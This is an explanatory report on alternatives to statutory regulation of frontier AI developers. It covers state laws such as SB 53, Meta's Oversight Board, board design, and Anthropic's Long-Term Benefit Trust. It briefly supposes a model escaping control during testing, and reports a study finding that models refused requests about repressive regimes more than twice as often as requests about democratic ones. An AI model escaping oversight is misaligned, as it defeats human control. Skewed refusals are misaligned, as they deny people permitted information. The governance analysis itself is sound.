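# Oversight boards, market incentives and treaties as alternatives to statutory regulation of AI developers

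## What a statute does and why people look for substitutes

Governments regulate most hazardous industries by statute. A legislature sets duties, and a public regulator usually enforces them with penalties. Few such statutes yet cover frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of the constraint on these companies comes from other sources, such as their own charters, contracts with outside testers, public pledges, and the demands of customers and insurers. Governments also constrain one another by treaty. These are all non-statutory tools, meaning arrangements that constrain developers or governments but don't come from a regulatory statute. How well they can substitute for a statute depends on what a statute does.

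### The parts of a statute

A regulatory statute imposes a duty, grants a power to obtain information, names a decision-maker, sets a penalty, and covers firms that never consented. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), one of the first laws written for frontier developers, does all of these.

Its central duty is that each large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", which describes how the company tests its models for catastrophic risk and what it does about the results. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours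 if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the law protects employees who disclose dangers. The Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties.

The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Unlike a charter, contract or pledge, the law binds every company above its thresholds, whether or not the company supported the bill.

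A statute can still require little of developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that SB 53 relies on transparency and disclosure rather than limits on what a model may be able to do. A developer writes its own framework and may change it, so long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the main companies were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, but it judged that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The law now requires a large developer to have a framework and keep to it, and prohibits materially false statements about doing so.

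### Boards, market incentives and treaties

The alternatives fall into three groups. The first includes oversight boards, which sit outside a company's management and have a written power to review its decisions. Some boards issue binding decisions, which the company has committed to carry out, and others make recommendations that it only has to answer. The group also includes trusts and foundations that choose a company's directors, and the public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In each case the power comes largely from documents that the company or its founders drew up.

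Market incentives work through money. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes four: insurance, auditing, procurement, and the checks investors make before committing capital. An auditor is an outside organisation that examines a developer's models or safety practices and reports on them. People in AI often call it a "third-party evaluator", or an "embedded evaluator" if its staff work inside the developer with access similar to an employee's. Companies also fund industry standards bodies to write rules for them and sometimes to inspect or discipline members. These bodies are also a market incentive, because their power over a company depends on what membership is worth to it.

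Treaties bind states, so a government that has promised to restrain AI development must still restrain its own companies, usually through domestic law. A treaty therefore tends to complement a statute more than replace it. A treaty also needs verification, which means checking through inspection, measurement or intelligence that the other parties are complying.

### Why a developer left alone may spend too little on safety

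The economic case for any of these tools starts from the externality, a harm that a company's activity causes to people outside the company. Suppose a safety measure costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $50 billion harm by one percentage point. Society gains $500 million in expectation, or $300 million after paying for the measure. A firm that expects to bear a tenth of the harm gains only $50 million, so it would lose $150 million on the measure and does not adopt it.

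If the firm expects to bear a share *s* of the harm, it will buy the measure when *s* × 0.01 × $50 billion exceeds $200 million, which happens once *s* passes 40 per cent. The share may be well below that for ordinary reasons. The firm may be judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause. Victims may be unable to show whose model hurt them, or may live in countries whose courts cannot reach the firm.

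Competition further weakens the firm's incentive to take the measure. Suppose the measure also delays a release by some weeks, and rivals take $300 million of profit from the firm in that time. Most of that money only moves from one company to another, so society loses little of it, but the firm loses all of it. The firm's total cost rises to $500 million, so it would only break even if it were liable for the entire harm. If all the rivals delayed together, the firm would avoid the $300 million loss. But each company does better still as a free rider, benefiting from the others' restraint without sharing the cost.

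These figures are invented, and nobody can confidently measure a one-point change in the chance of a catastrophe. But the developers' conduct fits the pattern. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. In September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that the industry needed to slow down, according to Vinh Nguyen in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*. Companies that could comfortably slow down alone would have less need to ask. However, a company gives up very little by asking for a slowdown that binds its rivals.

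Outsiders' lack of information is the remaining problem. If customers cannot tell the developer that spent the $200 million from the one that did not, they have no reason to pay the careful one more. Better information would help, up to a point. Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment as

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) the expected return, σ(X) the standard deviation of that return and λ the investor's aversion to risk. An audit or a safety rating gives the investor a better estimate of σ(X). But E(X) counts private returns only, as Tomei and colleagues point out, unless someone deliberately adds the externalities. Markets should therefore do better at protecting a developer's customers than at protecting bystanders. Customers do have some pull already: AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. A person harmed by a model that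 somebody else bought has no such leverage. The paper itself disclaims the view that market forces alone can protect society's interests.

### Where statute stands in December 2026

Three US states have passed frontier AI laws, but only California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but it also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). SB 315 requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).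 From January 2028 it also requires large developers to pay for an annual outside audit, which neither of the other states requires, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as a de facto national standard because they are so similar. The European Union has postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, through an amendment in force since July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, rather than the training of frontier models.

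The US Congress has passed no frontier AI law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on December 4. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and an evaluation regime, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills leave the testing to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that certify developers under government licence. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies, hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models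 take against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of the draft's other measures would start only after 18 months.

### The case for substitutes and the case against

Deadlock in Congress is the most practical reason to look for substitutes for a statute. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). President Trump's opposition to regulation made agreement harder, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, which may change the odds of passing a statute, though the president can still veto one. In the meantime, a company can contract with an auditor.

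Advocates of substitutes also argue that law changes too slowly to keep up with AI. A standard example is California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Critics said its fixed computing threshold would become outdated, covering routine models while missing smaller ones that reached dangerous capabilities through more efficient training, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts. SB 53 also uses a computing threshold, so the worry remains. But people who make this argument often still want a statute of a different kind. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, praised the FRONTIER Act in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, saying that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), thinks the technology changes faster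 than prescriptive rules can track and concludes that mandatory transparency is the right place to start. New York's rule-making office is another way to address the problem, since an agency can revise a rule without a new legislative vote.

The argument for substitutes based on expertise is more evenly balanced. Developers and the specialists who test their models know things that few civil servants do, and a legal power is of little use to an agency without the staff to exercise it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that a proposed federal testing requirement would bind only in proportion to the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. But the institute also notes that there are only about five frontier labs, few enough that a government team might test their models faster and more independently than a private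 industry built from scratch.

An American statute also cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing a model for anyone to download, and Nguyen notes that American institutions are already trying out such models, most of them Chinese, for serious decisions. A treaty might bind the foreign developer's government, and a bank in Ohio can refuse to use a model from any country, but an oversight board has no authority beyond the company that created it.

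A large objection to these substitutes is that the regulated party can leave the arrangement or rewrite it. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, wants a law under which Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that Congress failed when it left social media companies to regulate themselves, and he counts foreign interference online as a second failure. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, applies the objection to the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building. That body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers and which, Austin argues, works only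 because a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. No public regulator oversees the AI body or the accord that the developers signed at the White House in September 2026, which is only "morally binding".

The objection is strong but sometimes overstated. Leaving can be expensive, for instance if a developer's largest customers or its insurer insist on the arrangement. Statutes can also change. New York amended the RAISE Act before it took effect to bring it closer to California's law, and the EU postponed its own deadlines. But a legislature has to change a law in public, by a vote in which the company concerned does not take part. Nguyen would combine the two approaches by having Congress authorise an industry self-regulatory body and give it the power to enforce standards.

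### Five questions for comparing the tools

Boards, insurance premiums and treaties seem to have little in common, but we can compare them by asking the same five questions about each. These questions closely match the parts of a statute.

1. **What can it find out?** SB 53 obliges developers to report incidents they would rather keep quiet. A tool without such a power sees what the developer chooses or has contracted to show.
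2. **Who decides?** The person who judges whether a developer has fallen short may be a public official, a trustee, an underwriter or the developer's own chief executive. It matters who appoints and pays that person.
3. **Whom does it bind?** A tool that covers only the willing may miss the most reckless developer, and it leaves the careful ones exposed to the competitive loss in the example above.
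4. **What does a breach cost?** The firm in the example is $150 million better off without the safety measure. Even if Illinois law required that measure, a first fine of at most $1 million would not change the firm's arithmetic. Losing a major customer might.
5. **Who can abolish it?** A state legislature can repeal its own law, and Congress can override it. A company may be able to amend its charter, an insurer can decline to renew a policy, and most treaties let a state withdraw after giving notice.

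## External oversight boards and the record of Meta's

The best-known oversight board belongs to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and has ruled on disputed posts since January 2021. Several of its members now argue that AI developers should set up similar boards. How much such a board could do depends first on how the company designs it.

### Five design choices

In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier divide the design into five choices: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision rules and resources. They define an ethics board as any collective body meant to promote a company's ethical behaviour, so they consider committees of employees as well as outside bodies.

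An oversight board might advise the company's directors, oversee model releases, help to assess risks, review risk management as a whole, interpret the company's ethics principles, or take reports from whistleblowers. A board that advises the directors can address the largest questions, such as research priorities and whose investment to accept, but the directors can ignore its advice. Overseeing releases is a narrower role but probably a more powerful one, because the company can still stop a release at that point. Helping with risk assessments can backfire if the company's own staff take less care because they expect the board to catch their mistakes. Interpreting the principles is most effective when the company publishes them and accepts the board's reading as binding.

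A board's legal structure largely determines how independent it can be. An external board is a separate legal entity, and its contract can oblige the company to carry out its decisions. An internal board consists of employees, so management can disband it, and members who object to a profitable product may suffer for it at work. But an internal board learns more, and sooner, than an external one, which starts with public information and whatever the company decides to share. DeepMind's internal review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an external board, because it would take real power away from them.

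The company has to appoint the first members, either directly or through a formation committee. If it also appoints their successors, it can change the board's direction over time without overruling it. A board that chooses its own new members is harder to steer. Members should be removable only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never for the substance of their decisions. Part-time members are easier to recruit than full-time ones, but they have less chance to learn how the company works.

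A board's procedural rules affect what it can do. A high quorum makes it hard to adopt any decision, and a board that can hold urgent meetings only at the company's request cannot respond to an emergency unless the company asks it to meet. Whether the board's decisions are binding matters more. Even a binding decision rests on a contract, so the worst legal consequence of defying it is liability for breach. A board without binding powers can still publish its objections, and its members can resign in protest. Employees may then threaten to leave too, which could worry a company short of talent.

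A board's resources include money and information. A company that pays a board directly can use the next budget as leverage, so the paper favours indirect funding, such as paying several years' money into a trust. Information is harder to secure. The company might withhold documents, delay them, or hide the important part in a long file. A board therefore needs to check what the company provides against other sources, such as trusted employees, internal auditors and outside testers.

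### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Meta, then called Facebook, announced its Oversight Board in 2018, when it was being criticized over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and its failure to deal with hate speech during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. A charter sets out the Board's powers, and bylaws govern its procedures.

A trust and a limited liability company separate Meta from the members of its Oversight Board. Meta funds the trust and appoints its trustees. The trust funds the company, which the trustees manage. The company contracts with the members, who review decisions about content on Meta's platforms. Meta therefore does not directly control the members' pay.

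Meta chose many of the Oversight Board's first members, but the Board now recruits its own, according to *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a Just Security article by a founding member. A membership committee proposes candidates and recommends whether to renew or remove existing members. The public can also suggest candidates. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice, for a maximum of nine years. Meta cannot fire members, and its current and former employees cannot join. The Board had 20 members in July (Oversight Board, 2026).

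Users can appeal to the Board over Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up, and Meta can refer difficult cases itself. A committee of Board members sets the criteria for selecting cases. The Board then questions Meta, invites public comments and decides by a majority of the members present, who may not abstain or vote by proxy. In urgent cases it rules within 30 days of accepting the case, as it did in 2023 when it overturned Meta's removal of a video showing a kidnapping during the Hamas attack of October 7.

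The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts are binding, and Meta must restore or remove the post accordingly. The Board also makes recommendations about Meta's rules and systems, which Meta must answer within 60 days but may refuse, according to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. The Board's policy advisory opinions, which address wider questions, are not binding either. Its opinion on "cross-check", a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal, contained 32 recommendations.

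Meta committed $130 million to the Board at its launch in 2020, $150 million in 2022, and at least $30 million a year for three years in 2024, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. The Board is funded through an irrevocable trust, so Meta cannot take back committed money if it dislikes a ruling. But Meta is the trust's only contributor, according to Just Security. The Board's protection from Meta is therefore strongest just after a new commitment and weakens as the money runs down.

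### What the Board has changed

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the Board, write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that it had issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026. By the Board's own account, Meta has kept every type of promise it made, by following the rulings and answering the recommendations. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counts 326 recommendations answered by the end of 2025.

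Meta can answer a recommendation by refusing it. The Oversight Board calculates that Meta has implemented 75 per cent of its recommendations, which would be about 245 out of 326. Yoshino and Lemos describe the same 75 per cent more cautiously, as the share that Meta adopted "either whole or in part".

The Board's individual rulings reach only a tiny share of disputes. It issued two hundred rulings in about five years, or three or four a month. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hateful conduct rules. Those appeals went to Meta, not the Board, so they don't give the exact share of disputes the Board hears. But at that volume, rulings on single posts can correct very few of Meta's errors directly, and most users will notice the Board only through its recommendations.

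The adoption rate is a weak measure of that wider effect. It counts partial and full changes equally, and gives a clearer notification the same weight as a new policy for wars and riots. It also includes changes that Meta might have made anyway, and a board could raise its rate by asking for less. A single refusal can also matter a great deal. After Meta wrongly removed posts on both sides of the abortion debate, the Board asked it to publish regular data on how accurately it enforces its rules on violence and incitement. The data would help outsiders tell whether such errors were isolated or systemic, but Meta has not provided it.

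For some recommendations, Meta or the Board has measured what happened afterwards:

| Change Meta made | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Allowed an Iranian protest slogan meaning "down with Khamenei" | 29% more Instagram posts with the slogan, across the same pages, groups and accounts |
| Stopped treating most uses of "shaheed" (roughly, "martyr") near a banned name as praise for terrorism | 19.5% more daily posts containing the word among those with over 50,000 views |
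| Cleared backlogs in cross-check | 96% shorter resolution time for 90% of review tasks, between late 2022 and early 2023 |
| Added a tool to recognise breast cancer posts | 1,000 more posts sent to human reviewers over 28 days, instead of simply being removed |

These numbers are more informative than the adoption rate, but they are before-and-after comparisons, and a war could also make posts about martyrs more common. The cross-check result is easier to attribute to Meta's changes because the company controls its own review queue.

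AI labels are a good example of a Board recommendation that Meta adopted without solving the problem. After Meta began to label AI-made and AI-altered posts, Facebook users viewed more than 360 million labelled items over 29 days in October 2024 and clicked through on 6 million of them, or under 2 per cent. The share on Instagram was about 4 per cent. A label can also inform people who never click on it, but in September 2026 the Board was still calling Meta's deepfake rules inadequate (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*).

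### Meta's changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the largest change to its content rules since the Board began work, without first putting the plan to the Board. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and dropped hate speech rules that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ users. It also stopped looking for many kinds of violation and would remove those posts only if a user reported them. Critics asked what the Board was for if Meta would make such decisions alone, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*.

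Meta broke no promise to the Board by doing this, because the Board's binding power covers individual posts, while Meta writes the rules that apply to all of them. The company can therefore obey every ruling and still change the outcome for millions of other posts by rewriting a rule. In April 2025 the Board sharply criticised the changes and urged Meta to consider their possible harms. Later that year it took up an advisory opinion on whether and how to expand Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts, beyond the United States. So the Board had a say in how part of the policy spread abroad, but only after Meta had settled the policy in the United States.

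A second weakness, the Board's reliance on Meta for funding, became clear a year later. In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta had already cut the Board's funding in 2026, and it was referring fewer cases and policy questions. Ending all funding was not Meta's preferred option, according to Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026). Meta and the Board were also discussing a split, after which the Board would serve other platforms and find its own funding.

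In May, Meta agreed to additional funding that secures the Board's operations through 2028, the Board's co-chair announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* (Carozza). Reuters put the sum at $13 million, less than half of a year's funding under the 2024 commitment. Meta had transferred only half of the 2028 funds by then because talks about the Board's future were continuing, according to *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026).

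None of this shows that Meta used money to change a ruling, and the founding member who wrote for Just Security says the dependence has not compromised the Board's independence. But a company that can shrink its oversight board can weaken oversight without influencing any particular ruling. Meta also has a say over whether the Board can take on other clients. Working for AI companies would require changes to the Board's legal documents, and Meta has so far declined to go ahead with them, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*.

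### Google's and Axon's boards

Meta's Board has at least lasted, whereas Google shut down its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council about a week after announcing it in 2019. The eight-member council was supposed to meet four times a year and publish summaries of its discussions. Employees petitioned Google to remove two controversial appointees, and another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. Schuett and colleagues conclude from this that a company should leave the first appointments to people with enough time and expertise, perhaps a formation committee.

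Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had a more serious board. It had 11 members, held two official meetings a year, published reports and lasted three years. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the 11 members resigned. Axon replaced it with a council that gives feedback on a limited number of products.

Axon's case resembles Meta's in January 2025. Both companies had worked with their boards for years but left them out of an unusually important decision. Neither board had a right to see such a plan before the public did. Axon's members could impose consequences for the omission only by leaving, which also ended their influence.

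### The 2026 proposals to extend the model to AI

Yoshino and Lemos want AI developers to create independent bodies that take specific decisions and publish their reasons. They think legislation is necessary too, but too slow to do the job alone. Their minimum terms are close to a description of Meta's Board:

- irrevocable funding
- fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause
- members from around the world
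- published, reasoned decisions
- a defined remit that can adapt, and a duty to act
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response to both.

Yoshino and Lemos also want a board to judge a company by standards that the company cannot change for convenience. Meta's Board relies on international human rights law. An AI board might instead use a charter or a set of commitments that the developer has made in advance. They credit Anthropic for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints a majority of its directors, but criticise the trust's secrecy. They also cite their colleague Suzanne Nossel's complaint that the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for its Claude models has no enforcement mechanism.

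The title of Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors bind him so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. The image suits a board, which a company sets up in calm conditions to restrain itself later. *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), the Oversight Board's open letter of October 1 to the companies building AI, presents the board's collective case for such oversight. According to Sina Finance (2026), the letter calls for overseers who are independent of the companies, have diverse backgrounds and do not work in isolation.

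These writers know the practical problems better than most, but their institution also wants the work. The Board has sought to advise AI companies, and its plans for 2026 included pressing for safeguards in the design of language models (Carozza, *What We're Working on Next*, 2026). In July it published research on models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and Meta. The models refused requests for content about repressive regimes more than twice as often as requests about more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026). The Board did not need the developers' permission because it studied the models' answers, but it cannot make the four companies other than Meta respond.

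Meta's Board already meets most of Yoshino and Lemos's conditions, yet Meta was still able to bypass it in 2025 and cut its funding in 2026. An AI board on the same terms could be treated the same way. It would help to have an industry-wide fund, which the founding member writing in Just Security proposes, so that no single company could cut off the board's funding. It would also help if the charter required the developer to submit changes in its safety rules to the board before they take effect. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic removed the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was not to train or deploy models until it had adequate safeguards. A board that could only apply the policy would have had to apply the weaker version.

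It may be hard to find a company willing to accept these terms. By the fifth anniversary of Meta's Board, no other social media platform had joined it or built its own. A developer that volunteers for a strong board is probably already one of the more careful ones.

### Reviewing a model release

Meta's Board mostly reviews decisions Meta has already made. If it finds that a post was wrongly removed, Meta can restore it. The delay may have done harm, especially during an election or a war, but the remedy still works. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, cannot recall the copies. If the model helps someone make a biological weapon, a ruling six weeks later comes too late. The Just Security article acknowledges that oversight limited to individual cases after the harm is "structurally too slow for AI", and argues that boards should also anticipate risks.

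The difference is smaller when the developer keeps the model on its own servers. The developer can screen customers, restrict access or withdraw the model, so a late ruling still has some value. A staged release, in which the company puts out a weaker version first and waits for signs of misuse, would also give a board more time. Neither measure helps with harm that occurs inside the company before release, such as a model escaping control during testing. A board concerned with that risk would also have to review training and internal use.

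Technical access is a larger obstacle. Members of Meta's Board can read a disputed post and ask Meta for context, but nobody can judge whether a model is dangerous by reading a sample of its answers. An AI board would need test results, the ability to run its own tests, and staff who could tell whether the developer had tested properly. Meta's Board says it never gets as much access as it would like, even for content moderation. A board of lawyers and human rights experts would depend heavily on specialist evaluators, who are still negotiating for access themselves. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) reports that more than 200 people signed a letter in September 2026 on the minimum conditions for placing such evaluators inside developers.

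Obeying the board would also cost a developer far more than restoring a post costs Meta, which is almost nothing. In the earlier invented example about competition, a delay of some weeks cost a developer $300 million in profit, and even the Board's 30-day procedure could cause a similar delay. If the contract set a $50 million penalty for ignoring the board, the developer would still gain by releasing the model unless it expected to lose more than another $250 million through damage to its reputation, departing staff or lost customers. Meta's good record of obeying rulings on posts is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer would obey a ruling against its main product.

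The standard of judgement is also less settled. Human rights law has developed principles on when a company or state may restrict speech, but it offers much less help in deciding whether a 1 per cent chance that a model will assist a mass killing is acceptable. Schuett and colleagues count the choice of such thresholds among the hardest parts of AI risk assessment. A board could avoid setting its own threshold by ruling only on whether a release complies with the developer's published safety framework. This narrower job would be more realistic for people who are not AI researchers, but any weakness in the framework would also weaken the board's rulings.

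In one respect, AI releases would be easier for a board to oversee than social media posts. Meta's Board can hear only a small fraction of disputes about posts and has to hope that each ruling changes the company's conduct in millions of other cases. A frontier developer makes few enough major releases that a board could review all of them. The board's staff and outside testers could also examine each model during development, so that most of the work was complete before the planned release date.

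The contract would still have to specify what happens if the board misses its deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, the developer gains by sending its documents late. If it counts as refusal, a slow board can cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars, and the developer will press for shorter reviews or a weaker board when the funding is next up for renewal. A sensible compromise would start the review period only once the board has the agreed test results, and let the board extend the deadline once, for a stated reason.

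## Trusts and foundations that control an AI company's board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions made by the company's managers. A trust or foundation can instead choose a company's directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and a nonprofit foundation appoints all of OpenAI's.

Choosing directors gives a trust more power than reviewing decisions would. Directors can fire a chief executive who defies them, whereas a company can breach its contract with an outside board and pay damages. But the power to choose directors is slower to use, because a trust that objects to next week's release has to persuade the directors to stop it or replace them with people who will.

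### What public benefit status adds

In an ordinary company, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. Both practices push directors to put stockholders' returns first. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors have a wider duty. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for selling shares to the public, its directors must weigh profit, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its public purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

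The wider duty allows directors to do more for the public than it requires. Directors of a public benefit corporation could adopt the hypothetical safety measure, which costs stockholders $200 million and saves society an expected $500 million, and defend the choice as a fair balance. They could also reject it, and the people at risk could neither vote them out nor sue them. In 2023, Anthropic gave much the same reason for adding a trust, saying that the legal form allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public.

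### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with five classes of stock, which separate votes from profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and the prospectus describe them as follows:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote, split among all the shares | Yes |
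| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust's single share lets it fill four of the seven board seats. The general vote fills the other three, and the founders' share carries a majority of that vote, so public shareholders cannot elect any director against the founders' wishes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that Anthropic wanted the founders' extra votes partly to insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure.

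The trust's power has grown in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the original plan, which the three helped design as Anthropic's lawyers. The trust would elect one of five directors at first and three later. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), it has instead had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026, with an additional approval requirement for one of the four seats.

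A trust that can elect a majority of a company's directors may not have a majority at every meeting. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on October 7. The vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Even on a full board, the trust's four directors can outvote the other three only if all four agree.

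The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the share sale. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search, and the trustees have since picked their own successors. The 2023 terms required them to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about each appointment. According to Zinner's account of the final prospectus, the trustees appoint new members by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

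The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need, though under the 2023 terms the company could refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information. Anthropic must also tell the trust in advance about certain major steps, which loops says include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can also stop company decisions. If so, it probably acts through the directors. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

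### Who can overrule the trust

The 2023 terms allowed three ways to amend the trust. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders. They could also agree one with the directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would rise as the trust's power grew. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe", because it regarded the trust as an experiment and did not want to be stuck with a bad design.

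The share sale changed who could override the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule it. The founders cannot do so alone. The trust exists to hold the company's leaders to their mission, so it is a weakness that those leaders can override it with only their own staff's support.

The founders' half of this power does not depend on their equity. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of it, and they would keep the 50.1 per cent vote afterwards. Giving away the equity weakens their financial motive to cut corners, but they could then control the company while bearing little of the loss from running it badly. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote their share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses once their holding company has had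 fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

### Objections to the trust

Outsiders have had to judge the trust without seeing its main documents. In October, loops complained that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, and pointed out that the latter might bind the trust to choose directors in particular ways. The prospectus has since disclosed more about how trustees take office and how long they serve. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the trust. The company intends to publish such a report every year, which would give the trustees a regular chance to criticise the company in public, although in a document that the company publishes.

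Another objection is that the founders helped choose the first trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thinks the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or could cast doubt on the trustees' independence. When Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, became a trustee in July, Anthropic (2026) repeated that the trustees are independent of its management and investors and hold no equity. Only one of the original five, the chair Neil Buddy Shah, was still a trustee in October. That turnover helps, but a group that picks its own successors can also preserve the outlook of whoever picked the first members.

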